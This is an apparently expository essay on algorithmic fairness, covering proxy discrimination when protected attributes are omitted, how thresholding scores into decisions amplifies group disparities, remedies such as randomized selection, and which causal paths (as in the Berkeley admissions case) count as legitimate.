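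The averaged prices cover only 110.77 of the 112 claims. To close the shortfall, the insurer can add the same amount to every price, raise every price by the same percentage or change the weights. In this example, the weights that close it treat women as 48.3 percent of the population instead of 44.8 percent.

The method requires a record of A for the people in the training data, which insurers often lack for attributes such as ethnicity. It also requires people from every group at each feature value. If a feature is a degree from a girls' college, there can be no data on what a man with that degree would cost. The insurer must then guess that cost from other customers or drop the feature.

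The causal justification requires stronger assumptions. If A affects both the features and the claims, and no unmeasured variable affects both, then h(x) equals E[Y | do(X = x)], the average claim if an intervention gave everyone the features x. Lindholm and colleagues regard this as reasonable for insurance, but their definition does not depend on it. They define a price as avoiding indirect discrimination, in a statistical sense, if its calculation treats A and the features as independent.

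Even when its assumptions hold, the method leaves some group differences in place. If maths graduates do perform better, men would still get higher average scores, because more men than women study maths. Diabetes could remain a factor in health-insurance prices even if it is more common in one ethnic group. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the method as removing both the direct and the indirect causal effects of the attribute, which is too strong. The method removes the part of a feature's effect on the price that comes from using it to infer A, but A can still affect the price by changing the feature. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that they do not try to correct historical injustice.

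For the same reason, the method can violate the usual statistical criteria. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, construct a case in which average claims depend on one permitted feature, and A gives no further information about claims. A price based on that feature violates demographic parity and equalized odds, because the feature correlates with A among the insurer's customers. They see this as a problem with the criteria. Under demographic parity, one insurer could be forbidden to use the feature while a competitor could use it, merely because their customers differ.

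That is a good objection if the correlation only reflects who happens to buy from which company. It is weaker if the correlation comes from segregated housing or unequal schooling, which affect every insurer's customers.

Actuaries worry instead that fairness adjustments move prices away from individual risk. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, analyse this trade-off for tariffs that put customers into classes and shift money between them. They also point out that the results depend on the population used, since an insurer's current customers may differ from the people a regulator wants to protect. Likewise, in the hiring example, if men were 80 percent of the reference population, averaging would give both degrees 5.6 instead of 5. The degrees would still be equal, but everyone's score would include more of the bonus for men.

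### When the attribute distorts a feature

In the hiring example, gender affected the label. Kusner and colleagues consider a case in which A affects only a feature. A car insurer wants to predict accidents, Y. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and are more likely to buy red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to buy red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The graph is A → X ← U → Y, where A is race, X is the preference for red cars, and U is aggressiveness.

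Suppose the relationships are linear:

X = αA + βU, Y = γU.

Let A and U be independent, with variances v_A and v_U, and let all three coefficients be nonzero. We measure every variable from its mean, so the regressions need no intercept.

A least-squares regression on X alone gives Ŷ = λX, with

λ = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = βγv_U / (α²v_A + β²v_U).

Substituting for X gives Ŷ = λαA + λβU. Since λ and α are both nonzero, the prediction depends on race even though accidents do not.

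Now add A as an input. The equation for X implies that U = (X − αA)/β, so

Y = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A.

This is an exact linear function of the inputs, so least squares will find it, and the prediction is Ŷ = γU. If a driver's race were different but her aggressiveness the same, her X would change and the term in A would cancel the change. Kusner and colleagues conclude that leaving out the protected attribute can introduce unfairness into an otherwise fair world.

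Here, averaging over P(a) widens the gap between the groups' average predictions. Let α = 2, β = γ = 1 and v_U = 1, with two groups of equal size, so that v_A = ¼. The regression on X alone gives Ŷ = X/2, and the gap is 1. The regression on X and A gives Ŷ = X − 2A, and the gap is 0. Averaging this prediction over the two groups gives Ŷ = X, because A has a mean of zero, and the gap is 2.

The model needed each driver's race to infer from her red car how she drives, and averaging over race removed that information. The example violates the causal assumption behind the averaged price, because aggressiveness affects both the choice of car and the accidents. Buying a red car does not cause accidents, so E[Y | do(X = x)] is the same for every x. The averaged price still meets the statistical definition that Lindholm and colleagues use, which is a good reason not to rely on that definition without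 a causal graph.

### Fair labels and unfair predictions

Ashurst and colleagues measure the gap that a model adds. The *total variation* of a variable V is the difference between the groups' averages,

TV(V) = E[V | A = 1] − E[V | A = 0],

and the *introduced total variation* is

ITV = |TV(Ŷ)| − |TV(Y)|.

It is positive if the groups differ more in the predictions than in the labels. In the red-car example with the numbers above, it is 1 for the regression on X alone. In the hiring example, it is 0.72 − 2 = −1.28, even though the path-specific introduced effect is positive. The overall gap can therefore shrink even when the model adds a new penalty on one feature.

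The main example uses yes-or-no variables. A music school wants to predict whether students will pass a final test, Y, from the result of an earlier test, X. Half the students are women (A = 1) and half are men (A = 0). Half of each group has high aptitude (U = 1). The final test is fair because 95 percent of high-aptitude students and 5 percent of low-aptitude students pass it, whatever their gender. The earlier test is biased because all high-aptitude men pass it but only 90 percent of high-aptitude women do. Low-aptitude students of either gender pass it 5 percent of the time.

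Half the men and half the women pass the final test, so the labels show no gap. On the first test, 52.5 percent of men and 47.5 percent of women pass. Bayes' rule gives the probability of high aptitude for each result, and from that the best prediction of the final result:

| First test | Without A | With A, men | With A, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.903 |
| Failed | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.136 |

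Without A, the average prediction is 0.520 for men and 0.480 for women, so the model has introduced a gap of 0.04. With A, both averages are 0.5, because the model can account for the fact that a woman who failed the first test may have high aptitude, while a man who failed it cannot.

Ashurst and colleagues print 0.01 for men who fail the first test, but the figure must be 0.05, because all of these men have low aptitude and 5 percent of low-aptitude students pass the final test. With 0.01, men would average 0.481 and the gap would not disappear.

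The remedy lowers the predicted probability for some individuals. For women who passed the first test, it drops from 0.905 to 0.903, because a pass is slightly weaker evidence of aptitude for women than for men. Ashurst and colleagues note that a talented woman who passed might find this unfair. For men who failed, it drops further, from 0.095 to 0.050. If the school turns the probabilities into pass-or-fail predictions with a cut-off of 0.5, a gap of 0.05 appears whether or not the model uses A.

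Equalized odds would also prevent the gap. If a predictor of a yes-or-no label satisfies it, the gap in predictions equals the gap in labels multiplied by the difference between the average predictions for Y = 1 and Y = 0. That difference cannot exceed 1 when predictions lie between 0 and 1, so the gap in predictions cannot be larger than the gap in labels. But a model can violate equalized odds without introducing total variation.

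### When the best predictor introduces a gap

Ashurst and colleagues prove which graphs allow this problem even when a model predicts as well as its inputs permit. For an arbitrary loss function, the only requirement is that some feature that helps to predict the label has an open path to A. Without such a feature, an optimal predictor can ignore everything associated with A.

The conditions are stricter for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities. With these losses, the best prediction is the expected label, so the model can have an incentive to introduce a gap only if, in addition, A is not an input and an open path connects A and the label given the inputs. This means A must contain information that would improve the prediction.

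The music test meets these conditions because the first test is a collider (A → X ← U → Y), so gender is correlated with aptitude among students who failed it. The degree example would not meet the stricter conditions if the reviewers were unprejudiced and looked only at the degree, since gender would add nothing to the prediction.

Including A always removes the incentive under these losses, and the proof takes one line. If Ŷ = E[Y | X, A], then

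E[Ŷ | a] = E[E[Y | X, A] | a] = E[Y | a],

so each group's average prediction equals its average label. The theorem concerns optimal predictors, and a real model may fall short because it is too simple or has too little data. An ordinary linear regression is more forgiving. If it includes A and an intercept, it matches the groups' average labels in the training data even when the true relationship is not linear.

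A graph that meets the conditions allows a gap but does not guarantee one. To estimate how often gaps occur, Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models for each set of conditions. With a loss that counts only right and wrong answers, an optimal predictor introduced a gap of more than 0.01 in 20 percent of the models that met the general condition. With a loss such as squared error, it did so in 16 percent of the models that met the stricter conditions. The problem is therefore more than a theoretical possibility, but randomly generated models cannot show how common it is in lending or hiring.

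### When the attribute affects the label

Matching the groups' average labels is only desirable if the labels are fair. With gender as an input, the hiring model gives every man 6 and every woman 4. It introduces no total variation because it reproduces the reviewers' prejudice exactly.

The same thing happens in two variants of the red-car model. In the "High Crime Regions" scenario, X is the neighbourhood and itself affects the number of arrests, so Y = γU + θX. In another scenario, a university predicts students' later success from their academic records, and discrimination affects both, so Y = γU + ηA. The equation for X stays the same. In both cases Y is still an exact linear function of X and A, so a regression on X and A fits it perfectly:

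- High-crime regions: Ŷ = γU + θ(αA + βU) = (γ + βθ)U + αθA
- University success: Ŷ = γU + ηA

The terms αθA and ηA remain, so changing a person's A would change her prediction. Kusner and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but the coefficients on U in their supplement do not follow from their equations. These coefficients contain extra terms that depend on the variances of A and U, and a predictor with those terms would not fit Y exactly. The mistake does not affect the terms in A.

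In the three examples, the gap between the groups' averages depends on where A enters the graph. The table gives the size of the gap in each example, using the numbers above for the red cars.

| | Labels | Model without A | Model with A | Averaged over P(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees (A affects the label) | 2 | 0.72 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cars (A affects a feature) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Music test (A affects a feature) | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

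Averaging works for the degrees. Including A works for the red cars and the music test, though the law may forbid it. Leaving A out does not eliminate the gap in any of these three cases. In the university scenario, A affects both the record and the label, so including A reproduces the discrimination in the label and averaging leaves the distortion in the record. To remove both, a developer has to estimate U and base the prediction on that estimate.

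### Evidence from real data

Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools to test the effect of leaving race and sex out of a model. One model predicted first-year grades from entrance-exam scores, earlier grades, race and sex, and the other used only the scores and earlier grades. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.873 with race and sex and 0.894 without them. Race and sex therefore helped to predict first-year grades even among students with similar scores and earlier grades, which is one of the two conditions for a shift.

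To see whether the predictions depended on race, they fitted a causal model in which race, sex and an unobserved "knowledge" variable affect all the grades. They then simulated the same students with a different race. The predictions of both models changed, but those of the model without race changed less. If the causal model is roughly right, leaving out race therefore reduced the dependence on race but did not remove it. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted effects of sex on the exam scores and earlier grades were small.

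Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, studied algorithms for deciding which defendants to detain before trial. They noted that all the commonly used algorithms exclude race. Using data from New York City, they found that nearly all of them still include variables correlated with race, which produce substantial proxy effects that disadvantage Black defendants. They proposed two algorithms that eliminate these effects, and both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained. This tests the shift more directly than a comparison of average scores, because it measures what happens when the proxy effects are removed.

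*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports larger disparities for more accurate lending models, none of which had sensitive attributes as inputs. The study used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2 percent of borrowers defaulted within a year. Accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The disparate-impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the other group's, so 1 means equal rates.

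| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |

Unawareness does not produce equal approval rates in these results, but the groups may differ in how often they default, so the results do not show how much of the disparity comes from proxies for group membership. The comparison between the models is ambiguous too, because a neural network can combine weak clues to group membership better than a logistic regression can, but it can also detect real differences in risk that the logistic regression misses. Comparing each model with one that averages over P(a) would help separate the two explanations.

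The disparities could be reduced with little loss of predictive performance, whatever their source. Alcarva raised the ratio to 0.85 by reweighing, which gives some training cases more weight so that group and label are no longer associated. This lowered the AUC by 0.011. Another method trains a second model to predict the group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate. It reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, well above the original logistic regression's AUC.

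## How turning scores into decisions enlarges disparities

A model may estimate a loan applicant's risk of default at 30 percent, but the bank still has to approve or refuse the loan. If the bank uses a threshold, a small difference between two groups' scores can become a large difference between their approval rates. Let Ŷ be the score, t the threshold and D the decision, with D = 1 if Ŷ ≥ t and D = 0 otherwise.

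Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) give an extreme example in *Mind the Gap*. A company's managers used to hire 49 percent of the women who applied and 51 percent of the men. The company trains a model on those decisions with gender as the only input, so every woman scores 0.49 and every man 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the company hires all of the men and none of the women, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

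A threshold of one half is a natural choice because it minimises the number of wrong predictions, but here it reduces them only slightly. The thresholded model agrees with the managers 51 percent of the time. If the company instead hired each applicant at random, with a probability equal to her score, it would agree with them 50.02 percent of the time. Thresholding therefore increases accuracy by about one percentage point and disparity by 98 percentage points.

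### A small difference carried by a degree

The same thing can happen when the model never sees gender. Ashurst and colleagues describe a model that predicts from an applicant's degree whether she will pass a hiring test. As in their other degree example, 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women studied maths, and the rest studied statistics. Maths graduates pass 51 percent of the time and statistics graduates 49 percent. The pass rates are therefore

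- Men: 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.506
- Women: 0.2 × 0.51 + 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.494

The gap between men and women in the labels is 0.012. A model trained with squared error predicts 0.51 for maths graduates and 0.49 for statistics graduates, which reproduces that gap exactly. A model that outputs only yes or no, and is trained to minimise the number of wrong answers, predicts that every maths graduate will pass and every statistics graduate will fail. It predicts a pass for 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women, a gap of 0.6. The introduced total variation, which is the excess over the gap in the labels, is 0.588.

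Adding gender as an input removed the gap in the music test's scores. It would not help here, because gender adds no information about the hiring test once the degree is known.

The model's errors raise men's predicted pass rate and lower women's. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which concerns automated scoring of English learners' work, measures amplification by how far a model raises or lowers each group's rate of high scores. That shift equals the group's false positives minus its false negatives. In the hiring test, 39.2 percent of men are predicted to pass but fail, and 9.8 percent are predicted to fail but pass. For women the figures are reversed. The predicted pass rate therefore rises by 29.4 points for men and falls by the same amount for women, which accounts for the whole 58.8-point increase in the gap.

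The degree predicts gender much better than it predicts the test result. Guesses based on it are right 80 percent of the time for gender and 51 percent of the time for the test result. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Bias Amplification in Image Classification* (2022). Amplification occurred mainly when a model could recognise the group more easily than the class it had to predict.

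### Why averages do not settle the matter

The gap in decisions depends on how many people in each group score above the threshold:

P(Ŷ ≥ t | A = 1) − P(Ŷ ≥ t | A = 0).

Two groups with the same average score can have different acceptance rates. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.55, while half of the other group scores 0.3 and half scores 0.8. Both groups average 0.55, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts all of the first group and only half of the second. Thresholding can also remove a disparity. If everyone in one group scores 0.6 and everyone in the other scores 0.9, the same threshold accepts everyone.

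These examples use only a few distinct scores, but *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that the gap in average scores and the gap in decisions can differ by almost 100 points even when the scores have continuous distributions with bounded densities.

Plečko and Bareinboim warn that a score can satisfy demographic parity when the decisions made by thresholding it do not. This is true if parity means equal average scores across groups. But if the score is independent of the attribute, the same share of each group is above any common threshold, so the decisions also satisfy demographic parity.

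### The margin complement

To separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the score, Plečko and Bareinboim define the *margin complement*, the decision minus the score:

D − Ŷ.

In the first example, the decision minus the score is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for every man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for every woman. The difference between these values, 0.98, is how much thresholding added to the gap.

They then divide the disparity by causal path. A *direct* effect goes straight from the attribute to the outcome, an *indirect* effect goes through mediators, and a *spurious* effect reflects confounders associated with the attribute. If we sign the three effects so that they add up to the difference between the groups, the theorem is

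TV(D) = Σ [effect on Y + effect on (D − Ŷ)],

where the sum runs over the direct, indirect and spurious paths. The first term is the disparity inherited from the outcome, and the second is the disparity added by thresholding.

The proof has two steps. Every decision equals the score plus the margin complement, including the decision a person would have received with a different value of A. Averaging preserves that sum, so the effect on D along any path is the effect on Ŷ plus the effect on D − Ŷ. The second step replaces the effect on Ŷ with the effect on Y, and this step needs assumptions:

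- The analyst has the right causal graph, and apart from the measured confounders Z, no common causes link the attribute, the mediators and the outcome.
- The score is the best possible one, E[Y | A, Z, M], which includes the protected attribute as an input.
- Everyone faces the same threshold.

A lender that leaves race out of its model generally violates the second assumption, as does one whose model predicts poorly. For these cases, Plečko and Bareinboim add a third term to each path, equal to the effect on the actual score minus the effect on the best possible score. This term captures the shift onto proxies, which the two-part version misses.

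An inherited disparity can still be unfair. In the first example, the label is the managers' past decisions, so the inherited 2 points may result from prejudice. The theorem compares decisions with the recorded label Y, so it cannot detect bias in that label.

Thresholding can change the sources of a disparity without changing its size. Suppose a company's past hiring rate was 10 percent for women without a doctorate, and that being a man added 10 percentage points and having a doctorate added 50. Half the women and 70 percent of the men have doctorates. The best score is then at most 0.2 for anyone without a doctorate and at least 0.6 for anyone with one, so a threshold of 0.5 selects exactly the people with doctorates.

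| Path | Gap in past hiring | Added by thresholding | Gap in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 points | −10 | 0 |
| Through the doctorate | 10 points | +10 | 20 points |
| Total | 20 points | 0 | 20 points |

The threshold removed the direct effect of gender and doubled the effect through the doctorate, but an auditor who compared only the totals would conclude that it had done nothing. Plečko and Bareinboim use an example of this form to show amplification along both paths, but their printed formula does not hold for a mediator with only two values and would incorrectly give a total gap of 40 points here.

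### Applications to hospital, court and salary data

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the decomposition to three real datasets, with partly hypothetical decisions. In the first, a Boston hospital keeps intensive-care patients in its most acute unit if their predicted risk is in the top half. In the second, a court may detain people on parole in Broward County, Florida, if their predicted risk of reoffending exceeds 50 percent. In the third, the US government pays a starting bonus to employees who will probably earn more than the median salary. The protected attribute is race in the first two and gender in the third.

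| Data | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Enlarged | Enlarged | Enlarged |
| Court | Changed significantly | Enlarged | Enlarged |
| Salary | Enlarged | No significant change | No significant effect |

They report no path along which thresholding reduced the disparity. In the hospital and court data, a small minority of people accounted for much of the direct effect, so an average could hide large effects on a few people.

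In the hospital results, it is unclear which group the indirect and spurious effects favour. Plečko and Bareinboim say that both effects raise Black patients' chances of acute care, but under their definitions the negative values they report mean that both favour White patients. Either way, the part of each effect that comes from the outcome has the same sign as the part that comes from the threshold, so thresholding enlarged both effects.

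*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), by the same two researchers, measures the disparities in the Florida data. It compares actual reoffending with the predictions of Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS risk score. The figures show how many percentage points higher the rate is for non-White people.

| Path | Reoffending | Northpointe's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 |
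| Indirect (past offences and current charge) | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Spurious (age and gender) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Total | 8.2 | 17.5 |

The total gap roughly doubles, and about two thirds of the increase comes from the direct path. The difference between the two spurious effects is not statistically significant. These figures support the claim that the predictions enlarged the disparity, but they do not show how much of the increase came from thresholding, because Northpointe's underlying score may also have been flawed.

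### Weak and strong business necessity

If a court accepts an employer's reason for using degrees, it must still decide how large a disparity that reason justifies. Plečko and Bareinboim propose two standards for a path that counts as a business necessity. Both require the path's effect on the score to equal its effect on the outcome. *Weak business necessity* allows only this inherited difference, so the part of the disparity added by thresholding must be zero. *Strong business necessity* puts no limit on the added part. If a path is not justified, both the inherited and added parts must be zero.

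In the hiring test, the weak standard would allow a gap of 1.2 points through the degree, and the strong standard would allow a gap of 60 points. A court that said only "degrees are relevant to the job" would not make clear which standard it meant.

An employer who accepted everyone would eliminate the gap but violate the weak standard, because thresholding would contribute −1.2 points instead of zero. A rule that forbids only enlargements of the gap seems more sensible. Auditors should also follow the definitions instead of the printed algorithm. Under strong necessity, the algorithm requires equal effects on the score and the decision, which would rule out the enlargement that the strong standard is meant to allow.

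### Remedies

The hiring test shows how different the results of the main remedies can be.

| Decision rule | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 for everyone | 80% | 20% |
| Threshold of 0.49 for everyone | 100% | 100% |
| Threshold of 0.5 for men and 0.49 for women | 80% | 100% |
| Accept with probability equal to the score | 50.6% | 49.4% |

**Keeping the score continuous.** Ashurst and colleagues point out that some outcomes are naturally amounts, such as an insurance payout. An insurer can pay slightly different sums to people with slightly different scores, so it doesn't need a threshold. This doesn't work for hiring, where an employer must either offer someone the job or not. If the employer gives the scores to a manager who makes the final choice, the manager may apply a threshold of her own.

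Lowering the threshold in the hiring test closes the gap only by accepting everyone, which is impossible if places are limited. Raising a threshold can make relative disparities worse. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) examines a system that flags people in census data once enough of their attributes match. On average, Asian and Pacific Islander men had 2.5 times as many matches as Black women. At a threshold of three matches, their false-alert rate was 4 times as high (69.6 against 16.9 percent). At seven matches, it was 107 times as high, although the absolute difference shrank from 53 percentage points to 8. Whether the higher threshold is fairer therefore depends on whether one compares ratios or differences.

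An employer can also set a separate threshold for each group. As Plečko and Bareinboim note, this adds a direct effect of the attribute on the decision. In the table, men keep the 60-point advantage they get through their degrees, and women's lower threshold gives them a direct advantage of 80 points. A man with a statistics degree could rightly object that a woman with the same degree got the job because of her gender, and the law may forbid such a rule.

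If the employer randomises, accepting each applicant with a probability equal to her score, the expected gap in decisions equals the gap in scores, as Ashurst and colleagues observe. When places are limited, a weighted lottery has a similar effect. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply and the employer can take one applicant in ten. Taking the highest scorers and breaking ties at random would select 16 percent of the men and 4 percent of the women. A lottery weighted by score would select about 10.1 percent of the men and 9.9 percent of the women.

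One objection to randomizing decisions is that it is arbitrary, since two identical applicants can get different results. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) reply with the philosopher John Broome's argument that when several people have a claim to something that cannot be divided, someone with a slightly weaker claim should still have a chance of getting it. They add that a fixed rule overstates how certain the predictions are. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) points out that small errors in the score can reverse a decision near a threshold.

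Randomising also prevents many employers from rejecting the same people. More than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring-software vendor, according to Jain and colleagues. If ten employers used the thresholded model from the hiring test, all ten would reject every statistics graduate. If each employer instead accepted a given graduate independently with probability 0.49, the chance that all ten would reject her would be about 0.1 percent.

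The loss of accuracy is the more serious objection. Randomising lowers accuracy by about one point in the hiring test because the scores are nearly useless. If half the applicants scored 0.9 and half 0.1, a threshold would be right 90 percent of the time and randomising 82 percent. The employer could reduce this loss by randomising only among applicants near the threshold. The case for a lottery is also weaker when the decision imposes a burden. Broome's argument concerns people with claims to a scarce good, so it gives a court no reason to detain a low-risk defendant by chance.

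## Which causal paths count as legitimate

A court must find a causal path legitimate before it can decide how large a disparity the path may carry. The classic dispute over legitimacy concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Departments chose their own students, but the university-wide figures looked like discrimination against women. The university admitted 44 percent of the 8,442 men who applied and 35 percent of the 4,321 women. The table gives figures for six majors from DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*.

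| Major | Share of men's applications | Men admitted | Share of women's applications | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 62% | 6% | 82% |
| B | 21% | 63% | 1% | 68% |
| C | 12% | 37% | 32% | 34% |
| D | 15% | 33% | 20% | 35% |
| E | 7% | 28% | 21% | 24% |
| F | 14% | 6% | 19% | 7% |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six majors and a slightly lower rate in the other two, C and E. Yet across all six, 45 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women were admitted. Just over half of the men applied to A or B, the easiest majors to enter, compared with 7 percent of the women. If the men had applied to each major in the same proportions as the women and kept their own admission rate in each, only 30 percent of them would have been admitted.

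Gender (A) can affect the admission decision (D) directly, A → D, or through the choice of department (M), A → M → D. In these figures, the gap arises through the choice of department, and the direct effect puts women at little or no disadvantage. This interpretation assumes that the men and women who applied to the same department were about equally qualified.

The argument for excusing the gap is that applicants chose their departments, and a department with many applicants per place has to reject most of them, whatever their gender. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell analysed the data in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975) and concluded that the admissions committees seemed "quite fair on the whole".

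The same paper contains the case against treating the path through department choice as legitimate. The departments that were easier to enter tended to require more undergraduate mathematics, and Bickel and colleagues wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and less well-funded fields. If so, discrimination in schools helped produce the choice used to justify the admissions gap. The arrow from department to admission also reflects a policy, since a university can fund more places in crowded fields. So even if the admissions committees treated applicants fairly, the schools and the university may still be partly responsible for the gap.

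### The sceptic and the benevolent observer

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) generalizes from the Berkeley case by defining a *resolving variable* as one that the protected attribute influences in a way accepted as non-discriminatory. People who excuse the Berkeley gap are treating department choice as a resolving variable.

A sceptic objects to every causal path from A to the prediction unless a resolving variable blocks it. Formally, a variable V exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if V is not resolving and there is a directed path from A to V (one whose arrows all point towards V) that does not pass through a resolving variable. If department choice is resolving, the Berkeley decisions exhibit unresolved discrimination only if gender also affects them through another path.

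A benevolent observer accepts every path unless it runs through a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues use "proxy" more narrowly than usual, to mean an effect of A that the analyst has decided should not influence the prediction. They call a forbidden path *potential* proxy discrimination because a proxy's influence along one path can cancel its influence along another.

In the loan example, race affects predicted risk along A → P → Ŷ and A → P → M → Ŷ, where P is neighbourhood and M is the credit file. A sceptic who accepts the credit file as a resolving variable objects only to the first path, the bank's direct use of neighbourhood. A benevolent observer who labels neighbourhood a proxy objects to both paths, because both run through it, so the benevolent observer can be stricter than the sceptic. The sceptic presumes that any influence of race through an unlabelled variable is illegitimate,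 whereas the benevolent observer presumes that it is legitimate.

Under the sceptic's rules, if no variable is resolving, A may not affect the prediction at all, which resembles demographic parity. If only the label Y is resolving, A may affect the prediction only through Y, which resembles equalized odds. But both causal rules concern only directed paths, and neither the sceptic nor the benevolent observer objects to a gap that comes from a confounder, such as a difference in average age.

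The benevolent rule, read literally, would let a model use race itself, since the path A → Ŷ contains no proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid this by separating race from its observable proxies, such as a name or a person's appearance, and giving the model only the proxies. An analyst who follows them should therefore label the race entry on an application form as a proxy.

A more serious weakness is that the labels apply to variables instead of paths. Some women at Berkeley may have avoided mathematical departments because they preferred other subjects, and others because their schools had taught them too little mathematics. If an analyst labels department choice as resolving, both routes count as legitimate. The analyst could add school mathematics to the graph and judge each route separately. Kilbertus and colleagues concede that this would be more thorough but call it tedious in practice.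 They also give procedures for building predictors that satisfy each stance, though these require a known causal graph.

### Why statistics cannot settle the question

Even if everyone agrees on which variables are resolving, no criterion based only on the joint distribution of A, Y, the features and the prediction can determine, in general, whether an optimal predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this using two causal graphs that produce the same joint distribution.

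In both graphs, A and Y take the values −1 and 1, and A is equally likely to be either. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, and N(m) is a draw from a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1.

| | Graph I | Graph II |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows | A → X₁ → Y and A → X₂ ← X₁ | A → Y → X₂ and A → X₁ ← X₂ |
| X₁ | N(A + 1) with probability σ(2A), otherwise N(A − 1) | A + X₂ |
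| Y | 1 with probability σ(2X₁), otherwise −1 | 1 with probability σ(2A), otherwise −1 |
| X₂ | X₁ − A | N(Y) |
| Best score | X₁ | A + X₂ |

In Graph I, X₁ influences the label, as a skill might influence success in a job. In Graph II, group membership influences the label directly, and X₁ is a later measurement that adds A to X₂.

The two graphs produce the same data because, in both, X₁ equals A + X₂, X₁ has the same distribution within a given group, and a person with a given X₁ has probability σ(2X₁) of a positive label, whichever group they belong to. In Graph II, this probability follows from Bayes' rule, because group membership contributes 2A to the log-odds of a positive label and the measurement contributes 2X₂, which add up to 2X₁.

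Suppose X₁ is a resolving variable in both graphs. The sceptic has no objection to Graph I, because A affects the best score only through X₁. The sceptic objects to Graph II, because A affects the score directly and through Y and X₂. An auditor who had only the data could not tell the two graphs apart.

The Graph II result requires the developer to compute the score as A + X₂. Because X₁ equals A + X₂, she could use X₁ instead without changing anyone's score, but a resolving variable would then block the path from A to the score. The equations that Kilbertus and colleagues print set the score equal to X₁ in both graphs, which would invalidate the proof for Graph II.

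A variant that uses X₂ as the score in both graphs and treats only the label Y as resolving avoids the problem. The formula and the data are the same in both graphs, and the score satisfies equalized odds in both. The sceptic accepts the score in Graph II, where A affects it only through Y, but rejects it in Graph I, where none of A's effect passes through Y.

Both versions rely on finely tuned numbers. Graph II contains an arrow from A to Y, so A would normally help predict Y even after X₁ is known, but the coefficients cancel its contribution exactly. An analyst who assumes that such cancellations do not happen, an assumption called *faithfulness*, can use the data to rule out some graphs. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that cancellations are common in this setting, because people design predictors to produce them. Even with faithfulness, the data alone cannot show whether M is a mediator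 or a confounder, because the paths A → M → Y and A ← M → Y imply the same independences.

The Berkeley admissions table could look the same whether women freely preferred the crowded departments or their schools had steered them there. Records of their schooling might show which happened, but someone would still have to judge whether the path through department choice was fair.

### Moral criteria for a path

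People often excuse a disparity that results from choice, but choice is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a causal path legitimate. Judged by choice alone, a path through department choice is easier to defend than one through a credit file shaped by a childhood neighbourhood, since children do not choose where they grow up. Yet an airline may reject a pilot for poor eyesight that she cannot help. An employer may not reject an applicant for her religion, even though she could give it up. Choice is also a matter of degree. A student whose teachers discouraged her from mathematics still chose her subject, but from fewer realistic options.

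*Relevance* to the task explains the pilot's case better. It also rules out variables such as the hobby in the earlier hiring example, which predicted reviewers' scores only because it revealed gender. But a developer can easily mistake predictive power for relevance, as when neighbourhood predicts arrests. The test should therefore be whether a variable is relevant to the true quantity Y*, not just to the recorded label Y. Even then, a credit file shaped by discrimination can still be relevant to repayment.

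The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman offers a criterion that takes history into account. She argues that people have a reason not to *compound injustice*, which means using the effects of an earlier wrong as grounds for making its victim worse off. For example, a bank compounds injustice if it charges a family more because housing discrimination damaged their credit file, even if the bank had no part in the discrimination and estimates the risk accurately. Hellman treats this as a reason to be weighed against others, not a ban.

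Her criterion explains what seems wrong with some accurate predictions, but it is hard to apply. Almost every difference in wealth or education has some injustice in its history, so a lender would need to know how much injustice is too much. The criterion also covers people outside the protected group, such as a White applicant who missed payments because his employer withheld his wages. Ignoring a real risk can also hurt the people the criterion is meant to help, if they receive loans they cannot repay.

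At Berkeley, choice and relevance count in favour of treating the path through the department as legitimate, but compounding injustice counts against it. Relevance seems a sensible minimum requirement, since there is little reason to use an irrelevant variable that disadvantages a group. If a relevant variable carries the effects of past injustice, the decision-maker has a reason to look for another way of doing the task, though she may keep the variable when no good alternative exists.

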